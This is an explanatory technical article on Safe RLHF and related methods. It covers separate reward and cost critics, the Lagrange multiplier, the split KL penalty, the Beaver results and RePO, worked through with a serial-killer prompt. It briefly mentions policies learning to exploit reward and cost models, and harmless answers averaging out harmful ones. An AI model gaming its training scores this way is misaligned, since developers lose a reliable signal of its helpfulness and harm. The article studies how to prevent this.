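# Separate reward and cost critics in language-model fine-tuning, and whether they leave a trace in the trained model

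## How a language model is trained on more than one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using scores rather than example answers to copy. The language model writes responses, a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually care about several qualities, most often helpfulness and harmlessness, and these can conflict. Some methods therefore use a separate scoring model for each quality and a separate predictor of each score, and combine the results only just before updating the language model's weights.

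### The policy, the reference model and a dangerous question

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers call the model under training the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

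$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer saves a copy of the policy and freezes its weights. This copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it provides a fixed point from which to measure how far the policy has moved.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a complete, well-structured answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Someone who judges only helpfulness should prefer the complete answer, while someone who judges only harmlessness should prefer the refusal.

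### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. To turn such labels into a score, developers train a reward model $R$, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response. The usual assumption, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, is that the chance of a person preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

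$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, over all the labelled pairs. Suppose a helpfulness model scores the complete answer 3 and the refusal −1. The difference is 4, so the predicted chance that a judge of helpfulness prefers the complete answer is about 98%, and the loss on the pair is about 0.02. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

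If annotators give each pair a single overall label, and half of them put helpfulness first while half put harmlessness first, the loss on this pair is smallest when the two scores are equal. The reward model therefore learns to score the responses equally, although they differ sharply in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues avoid this by asking for the two rankings separately and fitting a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose output is above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. In this example, the cost model might give the complete answer 3 and the refusal −3.

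### The KL penalty

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy trained hard against it can drift towards responses that score well without being good. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. If only the two example responses were possible, and the reference model refused half the time while the trained policy refused 95% of the time, the log-ratio would be about 0.64 for the refusal and −2.30 for the complete answer. Weighting these by the trained policy's probabilities gives a divergence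 of about 0.49.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, partly because an automatic check of a mathematical answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Helpfulness and harmlessness can't be checked automatically in this way.

### The critic and the advantage

A score of −1 is bad news or good news depending on what the policy would otherwise have got. Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that most RLHF uses, therefore weight each token by its advantage, which measures how much better the token turned out than expected:

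$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction, and an advantage of greater magnitude moves them further.

The expectation comes from a critic, a model that reads a partly written response and predicts the score the finished response will get. This prediction is called a value, $V$. In RLHF the critic has usually been a copy of the language model with a value head, an output layer that produces one number instead of next-token probabilities. A critic can also share its main network with another model and add only a separate value head. *T1* (2026), which describes training agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a second full-size copy, which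 takes more compute than sharing a network.

The critic learns by regression, which shrinks the squared gap between its predictions and the scores that later arrive. Training can head in the right direction even when these predictions are inaccurate, because subtracting any number that depends only on the text so far leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the effects of the subtracted number cancel out on average. A good prediction makes the update less noisy. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows the critic a reference solution that the policy never sees, which also leaves the average update unchanged.

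### Generalized advantage estimation

The score arrives only at the end of a response, yet some tokens do more than others to decide it. Generalized advantage estimation spreads the credit by looking at how the critic's prediction changes from token to token. With $r_t$ for any reward received at step $t$ (zero until the last token, if one ignores the KL penalty), the surprise at each step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

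where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. RLHF normally sets $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discount. The advantage is a fading sum of the surprises from that step onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\kappa)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The decay parameter $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Most papers write it as λ, which also denotes the multiplier (the adjustable weight on cost) in constrained training.

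Suppose a policy refuses half the time, and its refusal is three tokens long, "I cannot help". With the helpfulness scores from before, the expected score before the first token is 1, halfway between 3 and −1. After "I", the chance of a refusal rises to 60% and the expected score falls to 0.6. After "cannot", the chance is 95% and the expected score is −0.8. The completed refusal scores −1.

| | "I" | "cannot" | "help" |
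|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Surprise $\delta_t$ | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Advantage at κ = 0 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Advantage at κ = 0.5 | −1.15 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Advantage at κ = 1 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

At κ = 0, each token is credited only with the immediate change in the critic's prediction, so "cannot" gets most of the penalty. At κ = 1, the surprises from a token onward add up to the final score minus the critic's prediction at that point, so the opening "I" gets the whole drop from 1 to −1. Lowering κ makes the estimates less noisy but passes more of the critic's errors on to the policy, because the estimates rely less on the scores actually received.

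Recent work tends to use high values of κ. Venkatraman and colleagues set κ to 1 and advise against much lower values for language models, and *T1* also uses 1. With a fixed κ below 1, the final score has less weight at the start of longer responses, so some developers increase κ with length. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sets $\kappa = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$ for a response of $H$ tokens. In long responses, the final score then keeps about half the weight at the first token when α = 1.5, and almost none when α = 0.1.

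The same steps would apply to a cost critic. The expected cost before the first token is 0, halfway between 3 and −3, and the refusal's cost is 3 below that. Training on harmlessness alone therefore makes the refusal's three tokens more likely, while training on helpfulness alone makes them less likely.

### PPO's clipped update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm behind most early RLHF. It collects a batch of responses from the current policy, computes the advantages, and may then take several steps on the same batch. Since the policy changes with each step, PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability under the changed policy and its probability when the policy wrote it. The objective is

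$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

A typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The objective then goes flat once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, or one with a negative advantage 20% less likely. If "cannot" has a negative advantage and had a probability of 0.6 when the policy wrote it, it stops contributing to the update once its probability falls below 0.48. The limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors, so if the probability of "cannot" has instead risen, the objective still pushes it down at full strength.

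The effect of clipping depends on how many steps the developer takes on each batch. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first step, so clipping never occurs if there is only one. Lambert describes taking a single step as common for language models, but he also cites Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models whose developers used four passes per batch for the smaller versions and one for the largest.

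The formula takes one advantage per token, with or without clipping. A method that scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately must therefore turn two numbers into one before applying the formula.

### GRPO, and how common critics still are

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped update but has no critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the prediction:

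$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For a group of two complete answers and two refusals, the helpfulness scores are 3, 3, −1 and −1, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token of the complete answers an advantage of +1 and every token of the refusals −1, so "I" and "cannot" now count the same. If all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Some versions leave out the division because it inflates the advantages in groups whose scores hardly vary.

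This saves a lot of memory. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), PPO needs four models at once (policy, reference, reward and value). A second score with its own model and full-size critic would bring the total to six. Critics are also hard to train. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to the same fixed policy, ten times at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied sharply with the random seed.

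After the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, the open-source community "has largely abandoned critics", according to Wei and colleagues. A survey of research agents, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), found that most recent papers used GRPO and a smaller group used PPO. But critics have been coming back in 2026, partly because GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which causes delays when an agent's attempts vary widely in length. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, sample one response per prompt and rely on a trained critic. In their tests, this method solved 29.8% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, compared with 27.0% for an improved GRPO. It was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.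 *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also reports that a carefully designed critic, using a single response per prompt, matches or beats group-based training. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), however, describes training on single responses without a critic.

Wei and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few responses. On mathematics, GRPO needed 256 responses per update to match the PPO variant that relied least on its critic. On terminal tasks it needed 2,048, the largest number they tried, and those tests had only one training run per setting. The critic seems to get more out of a small batch, which is useful when responses take a lot of compute to generate.

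Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and similar tasks, where a response gets a single score, so it is weak evidence of how often developers train a critic for harmlessness. It does suggest that most developers in 2026 don't train a critic for every score. A developer could also keep scores separate without critics by taking a separate group average for each one.

Suppose a developer trains a policy on both scores, and the trained model refuses the question about becoming a serial killer. During training, the refusal scored lower on helpfulness but higher on harmlessness than the alternative response. If training keeps the two scores separate, can anyone tell from the trained model why it refuses?

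## Safe RLHF: two preference models, two critics and one multiplier

Safe RLHF, the method behind the serial-killer example, keeps helpfulness and harm separate until the policy update. It uses separate rankings, score models and critics for the two, and each critic supplies an advantage. The policy update combines the two advantages into a single number, with a multiplier λ setting how much the cost counts.

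The multiplier comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to maximize a reward while keeping some cost below a limit. To their knowledge, Dai and colleagues were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. They used the method to train three 7-billion-parameter models, Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. The Peking University team chose the name because beavers build dams and the team wanted to build one for language models, according to PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*. The team released the Beaver models in July 2023 together with their reward and cost models, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Anyone can therefore still score a response with the models that supplied the training signal.

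### Two questions for the annotators

About 70 crowdworkers labelled the data in two stages. They first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because the crowdworkers judged the pair as a whole, one with a dangerous question could still be safe if the answer steered it toward something harmless. They then ranked several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

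This procedure comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a companion project by an overlapping team. *BeaverTails* published 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, along with 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. It required the harmlessness rankings to place safe responses above unsafe ones, so a ranking adds information beyond the safety labels only when both responses in a pair have the same label.

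In the first round of Safe RLHF, both responses were unsafe in 13,687 of about 31,300 pairs, both were safe in 12,811, and exactly one was safe in 4,837. By the third round the policy had become much safer, and both responses were safe in 83% of pairs. Most of the harmlessness rankings in that round therefore compared two responses that annotators had already labeled safe.

Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately takes some training. Dai and colleagues noticed early on that crowdworkers struggled with the artificial split, and wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the rankings. The effort seems to have made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of harmlessness comparisons, but on only 61.65% of single overall rankings. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers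 also checked a tenth of the labels themselves, and agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the single ones.

The advantage of separate rankings may be smaller than it appears from these figures. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, agreement was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single ranking in Safe RLHF. The prompts and responses differ, so this doesn't refute the comparison, but agreement evidently varies as much between labelling efforts as it does between single and separate rankings.

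### The cost model and its zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so its scores have no fixed zero. This hardly matters for helpfulness, because training only requires knowing which responses are better. But to check whether a policy stays under a harm limit, the developer needs a cost scale with a fixed zero.

The cost model gets this zero from the safety labels. In each harmlessness pair, let $y_w$ be the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for one with a harmless label. The loss for the pair is

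$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. If the complete answer to the serial-killer question has a cost of 3 and the refusal has a cost of −3, the first term is about 0.002 and the other two are about 0.05 each, for a total of 0.10. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the total rises to about 7 because the refusal, which is labeled harmless, now has a cost of 7.

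Dai and colleagues show that this is still a Bradley-Terry model. They imagine a virtual response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between harmless and harmful, and so has a cost of zero. Labelling a response as harmful then amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

A harmless label is the opposite judgement and has probability $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Nobody has to write the virtual response, because only its cost enters the formula. A cost of 3 means a 95% chance of a harmful label, and a cost of −3 means the same chance of a harmless one.

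The labels also put different prompts on a common scale. Annotators rank only responses to the same prompt, so rankings alone can't show whether a mediocre answer about explosives is worse than a mediocre answer about tax evasion. The virtual response gives every prompt the same zero point, which the method needs because it averages costs over prompts.

As a test, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings without the safety labels. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but the sign of its output matched the safety label for only 55.4% of responses. The scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The full cost model from the first round ranked 74.47% of pairs correctly and matched the safety label for 95.62% of responses.

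Accuracy on labels fell to 84.54% in the second round and was 85.88% in the third. The paper doesn't discuss the drop. Both rounds added prompts from red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers, and accuracy may have fallen because the responses were harder to classify. Roughly one response in seven fell on the wrong side of zero in these rounds, when the method used that threshold to set how much weight to give to harm.

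### A limit on average cost

The developer would ideally demand a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Training sees only a sample of responses and can't guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d$$

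The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. With $d = 3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower. Limiting the average is weaker than the original requirement, because very harmless responses can offset a few harmful ones.

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into one without a constraint by charging the policy for cost at a rate λ:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

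For a fixed λ, the best policy maximizes $J_R - \lambda J_C$. For a fixed policy, the best λ depends only on the sign of $J_C$. If the average cost exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive and a larger λ makes the bracket larger, so λ rises. If the average cost is below the limit, λ falls towards zero and training can optimize the policy mainly for helpfulness. Training alternates between small changes to the policy and to λ.

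### Two critics and two advantages

Dai and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation to estimate separate advantages for the reward and the cost, which requires two critics. In the launch script that PKU-Alignment released, each critic is a complete model with its own file path. By default, the reward critic starts as a copy of the reward model and the cost critic as a copy of the cost model. Neither is a head on the policy network, so the critics can affect the policy only through the advantages.

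Separate copies take a lot of memory, since each of the six models in a training run has 7 billion parameters. But because the copies start from the trained score models, they can already score finished responses.

The method turns each advantage into a clipped PPO loss and adds the two losses together, with a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the reward and $-\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the cost. The minus sign is there because the policy should avoid cost. As long as clipping has no effect, this is the same as running PPO on a combined advantage:

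$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}^R_t - \lambda\,\hat{A}^C_t}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the point where the method merges several scores into one number. The magnitudes of the weights add up to one, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on avoiding harm without making the whole update larger. At λ = 0.5, the reward has a weight of 2/3 and the cost 1/3. At λ = 5, the weights are 1/6 and 5/6.

For the refusal "I cannot help", with the same probabilities as before, κ = 1 and no KL penalty, the expected cost is 0 before the first token, −0.6 after "I" and −2.7 after "cannot". The finished refusal has a cost of −3.

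| | "I" | "cannot" | "help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness advantage | −2.0 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Cost advantage | −3.0 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| Combined at λ = 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Combined at λ = 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined at λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.5 training makes the refusal less likely, and at λ = 1 it makes the refusal more likely, although neither critic has changed its predictions. At λ = 2/3 the two advantages cancel. The policy then gets the same update from the refusal as from a response that was exactly as helpful and as harmful as expected. (All three tokens cancel at the same λ only because the example allows just two responses. With more possible responses, some tokens of a refusal could have a positive combined advantage and others a negative one.)

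The example also suggests a practical reason for keeping two critics. A single critic could predict the combined score $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, but that score changes with λ. The complete answer's combined score falls from 1 at λ = 0.5 to 0 at λ = 1. Separate critics don't need retraining when only λ changes.

Dai and colleagues also add a loss for imitating example answers from the Alpaca instruction dataset, to stop the policy from losing its general abilities. They gave it a coefficient of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, and didn't divide it by $1+\lambda$. Neither score affects this loss, so some of what the policy learned came from neither the reward model nor the cost model.

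### One step of the multiplier

The multiplier has an update rule of its own:

$$\ln \lambda' = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\, J_C$$

Here α is the learning rate of the multiplier, and $J_C$ comes from a moving average of recent cost-model outputs. Updating $\ln\lambda$ rather than λ keeps λ positive. The right side has a factor of λ because the derivative of $\lambda J_C$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$ is $\lambda J_C$.

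In the second round the limit was −3, λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. Suppose the average cost is −1. By the cost model's scale this average is on the harmless side of zero, but it is 2 above the limit, so $J_C = -1 + 3 = 2$. Then

$$\ln \lambda' = \ln 0.5 + 0.04 \times 0.5 \times 2 = \ln 0.5 + 0.04$$

and λ rises to about 0.520. The weight on the cost advantage goes from 0.333 to 0.342. If the average cost were −4 instead, $J_C$ would be −1 and λ would fall to about 0.490.

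A single update changes λ little, but the factor of λ makes later increases larger. If the average cost stayed at −1, λ would pass 2/3 after 7 updates, and above that value the refusal in the table above gains probability instead of losing it. λ would pass 1 after 13 updates, 2 after 20 and 5, the cap in PKU-Alignment's launch script, after 24. In practice the average cost should fall as λ rises, which slows the increase or reverses it.

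The same factor makes a small λ slow to recover. With these settings, raising λ from 0.05 back to 0.5 would take more than 200 updates at a constant excess of 2, and the whole first round lasted about 300 steps. A policy that turned harmful after a long harmless period could therefore stay harmful for some time before λ gave the cost advantage much weight.

The multiplier's starting value and learning rate need care, and Dai and colleagues changed them between rounds. The first round used a limit of 0, a starting λ of 1 and a learning rate α of 0.01. The third kept the second round's limit and α but started again from λ = 1. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that setting either value too high can lead to low reward, and setting it too low can lead to violations of the limit. The developer therefore still has to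 choose a limit, a starting value and a learning rate, although the multiplier removes the need to choose a fixed weight on harm.

### The split KL penalty

The KL penalty belongs to neither score, so the method needs a rule for where to put it. Dai and colleagues, in the October 2023 version of their paper, give half to each signal. With $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of a single token, the signals at each token are

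$$\hat r_t = r_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\ell_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\ell_t$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are zero except at the last token, which receives the full reward or cost. Drifting away from the reference model therefore lowers the reward and raises the cost. When the two signals meet in the update, the halves combine:

$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell_t$$

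The penalty's weight is β/2 for every value of λ. If the whole penalty were in the reward, as in ordinary RLHF, its weight after scaling would be β/(1+λ). With the paper's β of 0.1, that would be 0.067 at λ = 0.5 and 0.017 at λ = 5, so the penalty would be weakest when the cost model influenced the policy most.

The ICLR 2024 version of Dai and colleagues' paper puts the full β into each signal instead of half. The weight after scaling is β, which still doesn't depend on λ. Both versions list β = 0.1, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between effective weights of 0.05 and 0.1.

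Because the penalty is split, the reward critic learns to predict the reward minus its share of the penalty still to come, and the cost critic learns to predict the cost plus its share. The difference can be small. In the earlier example of the KL penalty, the refusal had a log-ratio of 0.64, so the half-and-half split changes its reward from −1 to −1.03 and its cost from −3 to −2.97. But a long response can move much further from the reference model. A total log-ratio of 40 would shift both targets by 2, as much as the helpfulness advantage of the refusal's first token. Anyone using the cost critic as a running estimate of harm would have to correct for this shift. The multiplier doesn't have this problem, because its moving average uses the cost model's outputs without the penalty.

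### Results on Alpaca-7B

All the experiments started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. In each of three training rounds, they collected responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set.

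Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Beaver-v3's helpfulness rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's according to people and 245 points higher according to GPT-4. Its harmlessness rating was 238 points higher according to people and 268 points higher according to GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 to about 80%.

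On this test, harmlessness improved without reducing helpfulness. Dai and colleagues report that in the third round the policy was already safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness while improving its helpfulness, which is the effect a falling multiplier should have.

Some failed answers from the earlier rounds both refuse and help. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined, then discussed which weapons would suit the purpose, then declined again. Dai and colleagues describe such answers as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless. The refusals may come from the cost model and the details from the reward model, but we can't confirm this from the text alone. The discussion of weapons could also be left over from Alpaca-7B, and a polite refusal could have earned a decent helpfulness score.

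These results are from 2023, on a model with little prior safety training, so they are weak evidence of how much the method would add to a current model. They also don't show which part of the procedure produced the improvement, because the prompts, labels, score models and limit all changed over the three rounds. The team chose the final models by comparing checkpoints from each run, to avoid policies that had learned to exploit the reward and cost models. For this they used human judgements on a small test set, together with reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. They did the same for the methods they compared against, which makes those comparisons fairer.

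### Which part of the method made the difference

Dai and colleagues ran two comparisons relevant to whether keeping the scores separate helps. In the first, they asked crowdworkers to give the responses from round one a single overall ranking, then trained a policy on it with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved noticeably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

Ji and colleagues give figures for what appears to be the same experiment. GPT-4 compared each trained model with Alpaca-7B, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained model. Two of the rows describe models that were trained with the multiplier but took their cost from 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, instead of from a cost model trained on rankings. The cost was either the highest or the average of the classifiers' probabilities.

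| Training method | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Multiplier, highest of 14 classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Multiplier, average of 14 classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| PPO on a single overall ranking | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Safe RLHF beats the single ranking by about 20 points in helpfulness and 14 in harmlessness. But the two methods differ in what the annotators were asked, the number and type of score models, the number of critics, and the use of a multiplier. Any of these could account for the gap. Better labels alone might explain much of it, since annotators agreed more often.

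Judging by the classifier rows, the quality of the cost signal seems to matter a great deal. Both methods in those rows keep reward and cost separate and adjust a multiplier, yet both did worse on harmlessness than the single ranking. Ji and colleagues suggest that the average does worst because the categories overlap. A response can fall into several categories without being more harmful than a response that falls into only one, but the average still penalizes it more.

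BeaverTails and Safe RLHF aren't independent evidence. Their teams overlap, and the papers very likely describe the same models. The reward model in BeaverTails has the same test accuracy as the first-round reward model in Safe RLHF (78.13%), and the cost models' accuracy on safety labels also matches (95.62%).

For the second comparison, Dai and colleagues kept both score models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight ν, so that the policy maximized $R - \nu C$. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these improved less than the model trained with Safe RLHF.

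This comparison is better evidence than the first because the labels and score models stay the same. It was meant to test whether a moving multiplier beats a fixed weight, and on this model the moving multiplier did better. However, the fixed-weight formula combines the two scores before they reach the critic and the advantage calculation. If the team implemented it as written, the fixed-weight runs had a single critic, so the number of critics changed along with the multiplier.

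Neither comparison isolates the effect of separate critics. A direct test would compare two runs with the same labels, reward and cost models, and sequence of multipliers. One run would train separate critics for reward and cost, and the other a single critic on the combined score. Dai and colleagues don't report such a test, so a developer can't judge from their results whether the second critic is worth the memory it uses.

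## What the harm limit constrains, and what the multiplier means

The multiplier λ in Safe RLHF sets how much extra helpfulness a response needs to make up for one extra unit of cost, the score for harm. For the serial-killer question, the complete answer scores 4 higher than the refusal on helpfulness and 6 higher on cost, so the two advantages cancelled at λ = 4/6, or 2/3.

If training finds the best policy that meets the limit, loosening the limit slightly would raise the best achievable average reward by about λ times the change, where λ is the multiplier. A multiplier of zero means that the limit does not reduce that reward, because the most helpful policy would meet it anyway.

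### What a final λ tells an observer

Suppose a developer reports that the multiplier λ was 0.5 when training ended. The same λ applies to all prompts. Questions about explosives may have pushed it up while questions about cooking pulled it down, and a reader can't tell from the final value how much each contributed.

The final value of the multiplier λ also describes only the last update, while the policy's weights reflect all of them. Suppose λ starts at 0.5, climbs to 1 and falls back to 0.5. If the policy still refuses half the time at each point, the combined advantage of the refusal's first token goes from −0.33 to 0.50 and back to −0.33. A low final λ could therefore mean that harm never mattered much in the run, or that a high λ early on made the policy so harmless that the limit stopped mattering.

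Values of the multiplier λ are also hard to compare across runs, because doubling every cost would halve the λ that produces the same policy. λ is part of the training program rather than the policy, so someone who has only the released weights doesn't know it.

Some methods fix the multiplier λ before they train the policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe "one-shot" methods that calculate λ from a formula for the ideal policy, then use the final value throughout training and for every prompt.

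### How harmless answers pay for harmful ones

Suppose a policy answers ten prompts, and nine of the responses have a cost of −2 while the tenth has a cost of +8. The average is −1, so the policy meets a limit of zero and λ falls, even though the cost model gives the tenth response a probability of harm close to 1. If the nine harmless responses moved to −3, the tenth could rise to +17 without changing the average.

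*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". One experiment started with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training against the average limit didn't make the model safer, but training that penalized each unsafe response did.

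A stricter limit helps somewhat. Dai and colleagues used −3 in their later rounds, and the ten responses above would fail that limit. But nine responses at −5 and one at +8 average −3.7, which passes.

A limit on the average can be checked from a sample, and it is also less sensitive to errors in the cost model. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, whereas a limit on every response penalizes each harmless response that the cost model wrongly scores as harmful.

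### Penalizing each harmful response

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces negative costs with zero before averaging:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The ten responses now have an average cost of 0.8 instead of −1, and the nine harmless ones can't offset the harmful one.

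RePO keeps separate critics for reward and cost, and splits each batch by the cost model's score. Responses that score at or below zero get only the helpfulness loss, and responses that score above zero get the same weighted combination as in Safe RLHF. RePO can't just replace negative cost advantages with zero, because a harmful response can have a negative cost advantage if the critic predicted a higher cost.

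This changes how the policy learns to refuse. The refusal "I cannot help" has a cost of −3, so only its helpfulness advantages count, and these are negative at every λ. Cost can make the refusal more likely only by making the complete answer less likely. The complete answer's advantages, 2 for helpfulness and 3 for cost, combine to $(2-3\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. If the two responses are equally likely, the refusal gains probability only when this value is below −2, which requires λ above 4. In Safe RLHF, λ only had to exceed 2/3. So a policy trained with RePO may refuse even though neither score ever reinforced the refusal directly.

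The penalty weight also follows a different rule:

$$\lambda' = \min\big(\lambda + \alpha\,\overline{\max(C,0)},\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

The bar denotes the batch average. Since this average is never negative, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that λ isn't a Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory requires some policy that keeps the average cost strictly below the limit, but the limit here is zero and the costs are never negative. Until it reaches the cap, λ is a running total of past violations, so a high final value may reflect harm that the policy stopped producing long ago.

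Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B using the first-round Beaver reward and cost models.

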